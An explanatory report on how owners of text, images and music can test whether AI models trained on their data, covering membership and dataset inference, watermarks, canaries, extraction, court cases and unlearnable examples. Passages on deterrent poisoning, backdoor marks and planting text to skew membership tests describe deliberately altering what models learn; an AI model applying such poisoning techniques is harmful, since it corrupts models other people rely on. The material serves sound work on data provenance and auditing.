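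Owners who have no unpublished writing can use a variant called post-hoc dataset inference, in which a language model writes the comparison texts. These texts have to resemble the owner's writing in every respect, except that the suspect model was not trained on them. That is hard to achieve. In the STAMP study, a word-counting program could often tell the machine-rewritten texts from the originals.

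If a service returns only text, the owner can't compute a loss. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the collection and measuring how much its answers change on the rest. The answers change more if the model originally trained on the collection. The method works only if the service lets customers fine-tune its model.

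### Estimating how much the trainer used

Dataset inference gives a yes-or-no answer, but a trainer may have used only part of a collection. Earlier methods for estimating how much was used needed reference models and pictures that the trainer had certainly not used. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) makes this estimate for image generators without either.

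Łapacz and colleagues first have another image generator repaint each of the owner's pictures. The new pictures can stand in for ones the suspect model was not trained on, because they did not exist when it was trained. The generator must be of a different type from the suspect model, since a diffusion model, for example, has an unusually low loss on pictures that a diffusion model made. Generated pictures also contain faint artifacts that photos lack, so the researchers add the same artifacts to the originals by passing them through the part of the generator that compresses and restores pictures.

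They then compute several membership scores for both sets and treat the owner's collection as a mixture:

p_U(s) = π × p_M(s) + (1 − π) × p_N(s).

Here p_U(s) is how common a score s is in the collection, p_M(s) how common it is among used pictures, p_N(s) how common it is among unused ones, and π the share that the trainer used. The repainted pictures give p_N. Nobody knows p_M, but the owner can still estimate π. Suppose 20% of the repainted pictures score below some value, but only 14% of the collection does. Unused pictures in the collection should also fall below that value 20% of the time, so they can make up at most 14/20, or 70%, of the collection. The trainer must have used at least 30%.

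On RAR-XXL, a generator with 1.5 billion weights, the estimates were off by about six percentage points on average. Testing 1,000 pictures took 42.5 minutes on one graphics chip, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train a single reference model. All five generators in the study had trained on ImageNet, which is small enough for trainers to go through many times, so a photo used once among billions would be much harder to detect. Łapacz and colleagues also did not test collections that the trainer had not used at all, so an estimate of 5% is no evidence that the trainer used any of the collection.

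They argue that the share matters because US fair use law considers how much of a work somebody used. But each of a photographer's photos is normally a separate work, so the share of a collection used is not quite the same as the share of a work used.

### Loss and watermarks on the same documents

Owners who plan ahead can mark their texts or rely on a model's loss later. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, July 2026) compared the two, using 1,500 documents about made-up people and events that models could not have learned about elsewhere. A language model rewrote the documents with green lists, the secret word preferences described in the section on marking text.

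They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, on 131 million tokens of mostly ordinary text that also contained some of the documents. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, each with its own key, and repeated them 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times during training. One group made up 0.05% to 6.3% of the training text. For every model trained on marked documents, they trained another on the unmarked originals.

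The table shows the results for 16 groups of about 94 documents each. The AUC is for the whole group, so it measures how well a test separates models trained on a group from models not trained on it. For the watermark, the twins served as the untrained models.

| Test | 1 time | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | To mark the texts before release; the model's most probable next token at each position |
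| Watermark, tested in the trainer's own text blocks | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same, and knowledge of how the trainer joined the documents |
| Plain loss | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The model's loss; similar unused texts to set a threshold |
| LiRA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same as for plain loss, and the computing power and knowledge to train reference models |

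After one pass, the plain loss was nearly perfect and the watermark was close to guessing, and the watermark caught up only after eight passes. The plain loss did so well because it was pooled across documents. For single documents, its AUC was 0.60 after one pass and 0.93 after 16. LiRA needs enough reference models. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues used only four groups, they had fewer models to draw on, and LiRA's AUC for a whole group was as low as 0.12.

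This comparison favored the plain loss in some ways. The documents were fictional and unlike anything else in the training text, so the overlap that hampered Duan and colleagues' tests hardly arose. A widely quoted newspaper article would be harder to test. An AUC also compares many models, while an owner normally has just one suspect model. To interpret that model's loss, the owner must know what the loss would be without training on the documents. The watermark test can produce a p-value without other models or texts left out of training.

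Either kind of access can be hard to get. An owner could get the next-token predictions through an ordinary service by sending the text repeatedly, one token longer each time, but that would be expensive.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then diluted the documents much further, in runs of 10 billion tokens. One group of documents made up 0.005% of the text when inserted once and 0.077% when inserted 16 times. Some models started from the finished Qwen model and others from random weights. A single insertion left no clear watermark signal in either kind. After 16 insertions, the p-value for models trained from scratch reached one in a million, the smallest value the test could give. For models that started from Qwen, typical p-values were 0.007 or 0.0002, depending on how the insertions were spaced.

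The plain loss separated the models perfectly in 18 of the 20 settings. But each setting compared only two models that had trained on the documents with two that had not, and a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in six. Eighteen perfect rankings can't all be luck, but they all come from the same two groups of documents.

### Keys that give false readings

The usual p-value for green lists is calculated as if the model's predictions were tosses of a fair coin. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this p-value can be wrong even after repeated phrases are removed, because a key can happen to favor words that a particular model predicts for a particular text. They replaced the formula with a rank test like the one for canaries. The tester scores the model with the owner's key and with many other random keys, up to a million in all. The p-value is the rank of the owner's key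 divided by the number of keys.

Across many keys, the p-values from models that had not trained on marked text were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, but a single key could still give a misleading result. In the 10-billion-token runs, one of the two keys gave stronger readings than the other even on models that had not trained on marked text. This happened in models that started from Qwen, and hardly at all in those trained from scratch.

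The rank test is correct on average over all the keys an owner might have drawn, but an owner has only one. If that key is a bad one, the test may wrongly flag several models that never used the data, and testing more models won't correct the mistake. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore also recommend screening keys before release, using representative models and text.

### Who else can run the test

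Membership inference can detect past use of work that the owner never altered, and the owner needs no key. But anyone with a copy of an item can run the same test. Carlini and colleagues point out that reliably identifying a few people in a sensitive medical dataset violates their privacy, even if the test misses everybody else. *idSCD* (2026) presents a white-box method for recognizing the datasets used to train a model and lists licensing audits among the method's uses. It also warns that the same signal could reveal confidential information about the training data.

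The danger to individuals is greatest when a model is trained on a small dataset for many passes, as a hospital's model might be. In the fine-tuning experiments with Qwen, using the plain loss to identify single training documents gave an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 after 16 passes. If a patient has a dozen records in the dataset, a stranger with copies of them can also pool the evidence across them, as an author can across documents.

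Measures that protect patients also weaken an owner's test. Shokri and colleagues compared several, including returning only the most likely labels, rounding the probabilities and reducing overfitting. Trainers can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. A test may still detect a large collection in such a model, but probably not a single photo. A company that refuses to reveal token probabilities to an author can say that it is protecting the people in its training data, which is a reasonable argument if it trains on its users' conversations.

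## What a test result proves to a third party

An owner with a low p-value usually has to convince someone else, such as a judge or the trainer's lawyers. Researchers call evidence meant for such a third party a training data proof. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, a 2024 position paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues (revised in 2025), argues that tests on ordinary, unmarked data cannot provide such a proof for a large commercial model, even with better tests.

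### The model nobody can train

An accusation is convincing only if the test rarely flags innocent trainers. To define innocence exactly, Zhang and colleagues imagine a trainer who has collected the owner's item x and tosses a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false positive rate is then

FPR = P( the test flags the model | the trainer removed x ).

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the probability covers every model that this training could have produced without x. Estimating it requires training the model many times without x. Researchers do this with small models when they run LiRA. The owner can't do it for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact method, and even one training run would cost too much.

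How often the test flags other unused items can differ from how often it would flag x if x were unused. In the paper's extreme example, models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other unused item is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a measured false positive rate of 0 on the other items, but its true rate for x is one half.

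The rank test for canaries avoids this problem because its randomness comes from the owner's draw of the canary. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask whether tests on ordinary data could rely on the same proof. They could if the item had been picked at random from a set of alternatives and publishing it had not affected anything else in the training data.

### Three attempted repairs

The most common substitute for a model trained without the owner's data is data from after the cutoff date, which the trainer cannot have used. The owner measures how often the test flags these later items and reports that as the false positive rate. But earlier studies of such benchmarks found that the test may only be distinguishing old writing from new. Zhang and colleagues add that no future test can avoid this problem, because the later items don't show how a model trained without the owner's older data would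 treat that data.

A second approach compares items from just before and just after the cutoff. One study did this with research papers posted in the months before and after the cutoff date of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and simple programs couldn't tell the two groups apart. This deals with the age problem, but only for the owner's work from around that date. A cutoff is also only the date of the newest data, so if the trainer copied the owner's website a year earlier, the test covers articles the trainer never had and leaves out those it did. Stated cutoffs can be wrong too, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may be more recent than the official date.

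The third approach, from dataset inference, compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Drafts may be harder for any model to predict, but the more serious problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write.

The earlier example of a novelist who draws the hero's name from a list comes from this argument. In the original, J.K. Rowling was as likely to draw "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter", and a trainer removes every excerpt from the books and uses only freely licensed pages such as Wikipedia. The model will still have a lower loss on the real text than on the same text about Leo Osborne, because of everything else written about Harry Potter, so the test would flag a trainer who never used the books. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web, along with everything it influenced, and training the model again.

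### Whether pooled tests escape the argument

The argument assumes that the training data is secret and that nobody can repeat the training. Neither is true of OLMo 2, whose developers publish the data and its order, which is why Banaei and colleagues had such good reference models. But an owner can also search that data to find out whether OLMo 2 was trained on their documents. Banaei and colleagues searched it, about nine terabytes of text, for matching passages of 40 words or more to make sure that their test documents were new to the model.

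Pooling the evidence from many items reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't supply the missing model. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) gives the null hypothesis of the t-test in dataset inference as

mean score of the suspect items ≤ mean score of the reference items.

The test compares the owner's data with reference items that the trainer certainly did not use. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the model was trained on the owner's data only if the two sets differ in no other way.

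*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tries to correct for other differences between the owner's texts and the machine-written imitations they are compared with. It trains one classifier to tell the two apart using the text alone, and a second that also uses the suspect model's signals. If the second does better, the signals add information that the text alone doesn't provide. For one author's writing, the p-value was 0.01 when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on it and 0.13 when they hadn't. This method improves on comparing averages, but a model that trained on Harry Potter fan pages rather than the books could also give the second classifier an advantage.

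*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, with a guarantee on the share of positives that are wrong. An owner would value that more than a good AUC. But any such guarantee depends on knowing how unused items score, which an outsider can't observe for a commercial model.

The argument is weakest against the coin-toss pairs in Banaei's experiment, because the comparison is randomized. But an author who copies the design has to toss the coins before publishing, which makes the choice of documents a kind of mark. Other people on the web can also quote the published document of a pair but not the one the author kept back, a problem the experiment avoided by inserting documents directly into the training data.

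For unmarked work that is already online, a pooled test can give good reason for suspicion, but the trainer can reasonably dispute its error rate. A court may still give the result some weight, because in a US civil case the owner usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. But US judges also decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to use in court, and its error rate is one factor they consider.

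### Near copies

A test can have a low false positive rate overall and a very high one for items that resemble the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) started with pictures that a test had identified as training data. They then searched other public datasets, generated new pictures and slightly altered unused ones to collect similar pictures that the trainer had not used. The false positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset.

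Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. Some genetic variants are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so analysts take the group into account when they calculate the chance of a random DNA match. Firearm examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time in older studies, where the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5% of the time in a study where it could be missing.

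News articles raise the same problem, because many websites carry nearly the same story. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on news articles. They set LiRA's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, using models that had trained on neither the article nor any near copy of it. When a model had trained on a near copy but not the article itself, LiRA still flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time.

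The real false positive rate then depends on how many unused articles have a near copy in the training data. If that share is π, the rate is

(1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%.

If one unused article in ten has a near copy, the false positive rate is about 11%. Deduplication helped little when Liu and colleagues removed articles that were at least 80% similar and retrained the model. In a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the less similar copies that remained still caused false positives more than 90% of the time. Paraphrases with different wording caused them only 10% of the time.

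Whether this matters depends on who wrote the original. If a newspaper wrote a story and fifty sites copied it, a positive result shows that the trainer used the newspaper's words, whichever copy they came from. If the newspaper only printed its own edit of a news agency's report, the same result is little evidence that the trainer used the newspaper's version. Liu and colleagues' test reliably detected that a model had trained on some version of a text, and they recommend reporting that without claiming which version it was.

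### How a trainer can respond

Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of pictures that a test has flagged as training data. The trainer, who doesn't need to know how the test works, collects similar pictures that everybody agrees were not used in training and asks the judge to have the auditor test them. If the test flags most of them too, the judge dismisses the case.

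Trainers could also offer a training log that omits the disputed item. Such a log lists the batches of examples and the weights after each step, so that anybody can repeat the calculation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how to forge one. Wherever the disputed picture appears in a batch, the forger looks for a replacement batch that lacks the picture but changes the weights almost identically. The method produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the pictures in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

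A forged log shows only that the trainer could have reached nearly the same model without the picture. To find out whether the trainer used it, a court can ask for the original records and question the engineers under oath. Kong and colleagues couldn't forge logs for unusual pictures, such as outliers, which membership inference often identifies with the most confidence. They removed one picture at a time, so their result doesn't show that a trainer could forge a log that leaves out a whole collection.

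A trainer who expects a dispute can have a language model rewrite the texts before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a model on such paraphrases and tried nine membership tests. The tests became much less accurate, although some signal remained in certain settings. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a trainer didn't use a text.

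### Evidence that doesn't need the missing model

Zhang and colleagues accept random canaries and watermarked data as sound evidence, because the owner's random choice provides the comparison. Both methods require the owner to act before releasing the data. Zhang and colleagues are a little too optimistic about the standard formula for watermarks, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found keys that give misleading results.

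The third kind of evidence they accept is verbatim extraction, in which the owner gets the model to reproduce a long passage. This works on unmarked data. Let P be the set of prompts the owner tries and U the set of plausible outputs. If all of these outputs are about equally likely for a model that did not train on the passage, then

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|.

For example, suppose a passage has 50 tokens and a model could plausibly have chosen between two tokens at each point. That makes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. If the owner tried 1,000 prompts, the chance that one of them produced the right passage by luck is about one in a trillion.

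In practice, nobody can count U, and the outputs are never equally likely. The calculation is most convincing when the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt is short. The output is not evidence of training if the prompt already contains the passage, or if the text is predictable, as when a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". A summary is also poor evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

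Extraction also doesn't show where the trainer got the text, which may have come from a long quotation on someone else's page. Most owners won't manage to extract their text at all. Even the easiest text to extract in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues would have taken a huge number of attempts, and every attempt adds to |P|.

### Making a mark count

A mark's p-value is valid only if the owner fixed the key before release, and a skeptical trainer will want proof of that. The owner can prove it with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or find a different file with the same hash. Before release, the owner saves the key in a file and deposits the file's hash with a notary or a public timestamping service. Later, the owner reveals the file, and anybody can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

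The file should also contain the list of marked items, the test and the threshold, so that the owner can't pick the most favorable test afterwards. If the key is short, the owner should add a long random string. Otherwise, the trainer could find a nine-digit key by computing the codes of all billion possibilities. A dishonest owner could still deposit codes for 1,000 different keys and reveal only the key that gives the best result. To prevent this, the notary can draw the key, or record how many codes each owner has deposited.

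The owner should keep the unmarked originals too. They help show who made the work, and an expert can compare them with the published versions to confirm what the mark changed. Some tests need unpublished material, such as the private versions that STAMP compares with the public one.

An independent expert should then run the test on a fixed copy of the model, under a confidentiality agreement. If the trainer learned the key before the test, they could filter the model's answers or retrain the model to hide the mark. The expert can also test models released before the marked data, since they cannot have been trained on it. If the test flags those too, something is wrong with the key or the test.

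Even a perfect result doesn't show who copied the work or where they got it. The trainer may have bought a dataset, or licensed the pictures from an agency that had no right to sell them. An owner can narrow this down by using a different key for each place they publish. If the model responds to the key for the stock agency and not to the one for the owner's website, the copies probably came from the agency. But each key then marks fewer pictures, which makes it harder to detect.

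### Forged claims

Somebody could download an unmarked photo, add a mark, post the marked copy and later claim the photo as their own. The test would correctly find the mark in a model that trained on that copy. That result would show that the claimant knows the key, but not that they took the photo. The photographer could dispute the claim with the camera file or an earlier dated copy.

People can also make a test falsely indicate that a trainer used their work. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) describes a disgruntled author who plants text on public websites. A model that trains on this text gets a suspicious score on the author's novel, even though the text isn't a copy of the novel under a loose definition of "copy" that both sides have agreed on. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, planted text made several membership tests perform well below random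 guessing. The same method can also hide the use of a text, in some cases by replacing a single training example.

This attack targets tests on ordinary data. A canary is harder to fake because the depositor has committed to the random string. But once the string is public, anybody can post copies of it elsewhere, and a trainer who avoided the owner's website might collect it from another site. Owners should keep their canaries secret and regularly search the web for them.

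### What courts have relied on

The best-known US ruling on training with books, Bartz v. Anthropic, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, as Ertan and colleagues point out, and not on any test of a model. Authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025, a federal judge held that training on the books was fair use but let the claims about pirated copies go towards trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025).

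According to the judge's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, including at least two works by each of the authors who sued. Most of the filenames in one collection identified the book, and for two other collections the company had also downloaded catalogs with fields such as title, author and ISBN. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* adds the dates and the name of the co-founder who made the first downloads. No test of a model could have produced this evidence. A test would also have addressed the wrong question, because the surviving claim was about copying the books, whether or not Anthropic later trained on them.

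In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the picture agency pointed to web addresses of its images in LAION's dataset, which the documentation for the image generator Stable Diffusion named as a source, according to Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*. By the trial in London, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK and had dropped its claim about the training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. A membership test can't show which country a model was trained in. In November 2025, the court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, and an appeal is pending.

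The judge made no finding on how many of Getty's pictures Stability had used, because there was too little evidence, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case*. A statistical estimate like the one Łapacz and colleagues have since proposed might help fill such a gap, if it worked on training sets as large as LAION's. Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim, because its visible watermarks appeared in a handful of pictures from older versions of the generator. The watermarks were meant to discourage copying, but they also happened to be evidence of training, since a nearly perfect Getty logo is hard to explain unless the model trained on pictures that carried it. The logo doesn't show which pictures those were.

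GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, has come closest to winning a case with evidence from a model. It had already won a case against OpenAI, according to *Gema setzt sich vor Gericht gegen KI-Musikgenerator Suno durch* (2026). On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled in its favor against Suno, a company that generates music with AI. The case concerned six songs. GEMA complained that Suno's versions of hits such as "Mambo No. 5" were hard to tell from the originals, according to ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026).

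A German court held that Suno's model contains copies of songs because people can extract them, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report by a branch of the British journalists' union. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly, and heard research on extracting training data. In effect, it relied on verbatim extraction, without a p-value. It also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, which the songs' reappearance could not establish by itself.

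In Kneschke's case, too, the photographer found his pictures by looking in a public dataset. So far, owners have mostly relied on disclosure, rather than statistical tests, to show that their data was used, but disclosure depends on a trainer publishing its sources or a court ordering it to hand them over. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can reveal that a trainer copied a particular website, but it doesn't list every picture. Rezaei and Liu suggest using membership inference during an investigation to decide where to look for further evidence. An owner could, for example, use a positive test as a reason to ask for the trainer's records.

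### Tracing one picture to one artist

An artist who sees a generated picture in a familiar style may want to know whether it came from their work. Membership is a separate question, because it concerns the training set rather than a particular output. In the MIT study *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) asked what would happen to a generated picture if the trainer had left out one image, or everything by one artist.

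Retraining a model without each artist's work in turn would take far too long. Dai and Gifford instead built each image generator from several smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their outputs. To remove an artist, they switched off every smaller model trained on that artist's work and regenerated the picture from the same starting noise. They repeated this for each artist and recorded the largest change in the picture. If even that change is small, no single artist was necessary for the picture.

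One experiment measured how much generated pictures changed when researchers removed images from the training data. It used 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest change shrank as the number of training images grew, whether the researchers removed single images, all photos of one person or all works by one artist. For example, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture that looked most like a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. It produced almost the same picture after all of Jones's paintings were removed, so attributing the picture to him based on similarity alone would have been wrong.

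Jones's paintings were still in the training data, since Dai and Gifford had put them there. A membership test could correctly detect a painting even though no single output depends on it. Access is the legal requirement that an alleged copier could have seen the work. A trainer who trained on a painting had access to it, although Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access".

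Their results also cover only the removal of one artist at a time, and removing a hundred landscape painters together might give very different results. They note that even generators trained on about a billion images occasionally produce near-identical copies of training pictures, roughly one time in a million. Whether language models behave the same way is an open question, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). In that article, law professor James Grimmelmann says courts will need other ways to decide whether a similarity comes from copying or coincidence.

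## Choosing a method, and using two on the same data

Many owners have little choice by the time they look for a method. If a trainer already has clean copies, the owner can only test whether the trainer used them. Poisoning that stops a model from learning from the data also doesn't suit an owner who wants a licence fee. The table compares the methods on timing, cost and the ways they fail.

| Method | When the owner must act | What changes in the data | What the trainer loses | What the owner learns | Access to the model | What defeats it |
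|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | Before anyone copies the data | Faint noise in every picture | Most of the value of the altered data, nothing else | Nothing | None | Clean copies elsewhere, grayscale conversion, diffusion cleaning, sometimes a pretrained starting model |
| Deterrent poisoning | Before anyone copies the data, with a public warning | A faint change that misleads the model about a subject | Quality on that subject, for every user | Very little | None | A cheap filter, too few poisoned items, a return to an earlier model |
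| Marks | Before anyone copies the data, with the key in storage | A faint pattern, a hidden string or a choice of words | Almost nothing, except with backdoor marks | Whether marked copies influenced the model, often with a p-value | Weights or probabilities for the strongest tests, outputs for some | Cleaning or rewriting, too few marked items, a leaked key |
| Membership inference | Any time after training | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the trainer probably used the data, with weak evidence for single items | Usually the loss or probabilities | One pass through a huge training set, near copies, no fair comparison data |

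Deterrent poisoning gives owners little evidence that their data was used, even when it works. If a generator draws cats when asked for dogs, its trainer probably used poisoned pictures, but anybody could have poisoned them. According to *SpectralCanary*, an audit needs a signal that is unique to one collection, appears in response to ordinary prompts and has a controlled false positive rate.

### Why hiding and marking conflict

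Unlearnable noise lowers the loss on a picture so far that training on it barely changes the model's useful features. A mark such as radioactive data works only if training does change those features, so the two methods conflict when an owner applies both to the same picture.

The noise also weakens membership inference. Suppose an owner adds the same pattern to all their bird pictures, and a model learns that pattern from some of them. The model may then give "bird" a probability of 0.99 for any picture with the pattern, including ones it never trained on. LiRA compares the outputs of models that trained on a picture with those of models that didn't, and here the outputs would be almost the same.

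Watermarking and membership inference are easier to combine because both depend on the model learning from the data. But the trainer must also not notice the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether a model can learn a watermark that the trainer cannot recognize without the key.

Ordinary watermarks avoid the conflict over learning because software reads them from a copy of the picture, not from a model. They can still compete with the poisoning noise for space in the picture. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 color values each. They wanted licensed users to be able to tell whether a dataset was poisoned, so that nobody would train on it by mistake. Their detector uses a key, which is a list of numbers, one per color value. It multiplies each number by the matching color value,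 adds up the products and reports a watermark if the total is high.

In one version, the owner reserves some color values for the watermark and puts Huang's noise in the rest. With 500 values reserved, the detector reached an AUC of 0.993, and a ResNet-18 trained on the pictures had an accuracy of 10.02%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was still 10.03% with 2,000 values reserved, but rose to 88.78% with 2,500 because only 572 values were left for the noise.

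In Zhu and colleagues' theory, the workable number of watermark values lies between about 1/ε_w² and √d/ε_p, up to constant factors. The number of color values is d, and ε_w and ε_p are the limits on the watermark and the noise. With both limits at 8/255, the range is roughly 1,000 to 1,800, which fits the measurements fairly well. Another kind of noise weakened more gradually, and accuracy had already reached 38.62% with 2,000 values reserved.

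One backdoor suffered in the same way. With 2,000 values reserved for the watermark, its success rate fell from 95% to 22%.

The owner can instead generate the noise first and add the watermark on top. With this method, Huang's noise kept accuracy near 10% at every watermark length, but a color value could change by up to 16 levels instead of 8.

### Reversible unlearnable examples

If nobody can remove the protective noise, paying customers can't train on the data either. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose noise that licensed users can subtract, together with a watermark that survives the subtraction. The owner posts the protected pictures publicly and sends licensed users the noise pattern for each class over a secure channel. If somebody steals the patterns and posts cleaned pictures, the owner can still read the watermark in them.

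Simply combining existing methods didn't work well. In one test, adding unlearnable noise raised the share of watermark bits that the software misread from 0.39% to 7.51%, or about five wrong bits in a 64-bit message. If errors are independent, the software would recover the whole message from fewer than 1% of pictures. The interference is serious mainly for an owner who insists on an exact match. An owner who accepts a few wrong bits could still recognize the message, because an unrelated picture has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching 59 or more of the 64 bits.

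Wang and colleagues' remedy is a second extractor, a network trained to read the same watermark from pictures that contain the noise. The first extractor reads pictures without it. An owner who finds a copy online may not know whether it contains the noise, so they run both extractors and accept a match from either. With noise of up to 16 color levels, the error rate for noisy pictures was 2.90% with one extractor and 0.81% with two. To get this result and keep the picture quality high, Wang and colleagues left the program that writes the watermark unchanged while they trained the second extractor.

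They tested the complete method with five kinds of network. On 100 ImageNet classes, noise of up to 4 levels lowered average accuracy from 72.78% to 6.76%, and subtracting the noise restored it to 72.23%. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 90.29% to 11.79% and returned to 89.96%. On Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, noise of up to 8 levels lowered it from 70.94% to 2.70%, the same as random guessing, and subtraction restored it to 68.56%.

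In these tests, the watermark's bit error rate was at most 0.25% on ImageNet and Pets, with or without the noise. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.03% with the noise. Each of those small images holds a 32-bit message, so at that rate about half of them would have at least one wrong bit.

A trainer can still get around the noise. Wang and colleagues designed it to resist compression, but average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures still rose to 39.12% after JPEG compression. When 10% of the training pictures were clean, accuracy reached 66.84%. The noise also uses one pattern per class, so, like Huang's per-class noise, it is vulnerable if a single original leaks.

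The watermark traces leaked copies but doesn't detect training. If a thief trains on the cleaned pictures and publishes only the model, the owner has no picture to check for the watermark. To detect training as well, the owner has to add a mark that the model learns, and that mark would work only in models trained after somebody removed the noise.

### An illustrator with 300 pictures

Suppose an illustrator has made 300 pictures. Scrapers have copied 150 of them, and the other 150 are unpublished. The illustrator can search for the copied pictures on haveibeentrained.com, which *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) used to confirm that pictures were absent from known training sets. A picture that doesn't turn up there may still be in a private training set.

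It is too late to hide the style, because a copier needs about 20 pictures to fine-tune a generator and can get 150 clean ones. Glaze on the new pictures might spoil the result for a copier who uses all 300, but not for one who uses only the old ones. Half a dataset is often enough to train a classifier too, as the experiments with partly altered data showed.

The illustrator should therefore mark the 150 new pictures before publishing them. *SpectralCanary* suits this case because it works on a collection and needs only the generator's output. The illustrator picks one secret image and blends a little of its broad light and dark areas into every picture. Marking all 150 takes about a minute, at 0.39 seconds each.

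Across eight test settings with cartoon characters, 30 generated pictures were enough to classify 94.8% of the generators correctly. Accuracy in the worst setting was 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. On sparse line drawings, the test recognized every picture from a marked generator while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the others.

In these tests, the marked collection was the whole fine-tuning set. A copier who mixes old and new pictures gets a half-marked set, and one who uses only the old pictures leaves no mark to find. The method's designers also don't claim that it works when the collection is part of a larger unmarked dataset, so owners can't rely on it against companies that train base models.

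The illustrator gives up prevention, so anyone can learn the style from the new pictures, perhaps better than before. Adding Glaze would be risky because it changes what a generator learns from a picture and could weaken the mark. Only membership inference is left for the old pictures. With a signal as faint as in the earlier pooling example, 150 used and 150 unused pictures would give a p-value of about 0.2, which is too weak to support an accusation. The signal might be stronger if somebody fine-tuned a generator on the pictures many times over.

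To check the mark before publishing, the illustrator can fine-tune one open generator on the marked pictures and another on the originals. If the test can't distinguish their output, the mark has failed and the pictures should stay offline. If a generator later draws a character who appears only in the new pictures, but its output tests negative, its trainer has probably removed or diluted the mark.

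### A newspaper that wants a licence fee

If a newspaper wants AI companies to pay to train on the 200 articles it publishes each day, poisoning the articles would put off those customers and could mislead the public. The newspaper needs evidence it can use in negotiations, so it should watermark the articles.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) tests fine-tuned models through ordinary queries, but it requires the owner to have a language model rewrite the whole dataset. Few news editors would accept that. A smaller change is to write two versions of one sentence in every article, such as the summary under the headline, and toss a coin to decide which one to publish. Editors would have to approve both versions before the toss, which means reviewing 200 extra sentences a day.

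Later, the newspaper checks which version of each article has the lower loss. If the model never trained on the newspaper's text, the published version should have the lower loss half the time. Suppose that training on the articles raises this to 51%. A month's 6,000 articles would then give a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence, while a year's 73,000 would give about 3 in 100 million. *RepoMark* (2025) pools evidence in a similar way for code. The owner makes several versions of each file with different variable names, publishes one at random, and later adds up the ranks of the published versions' losses.

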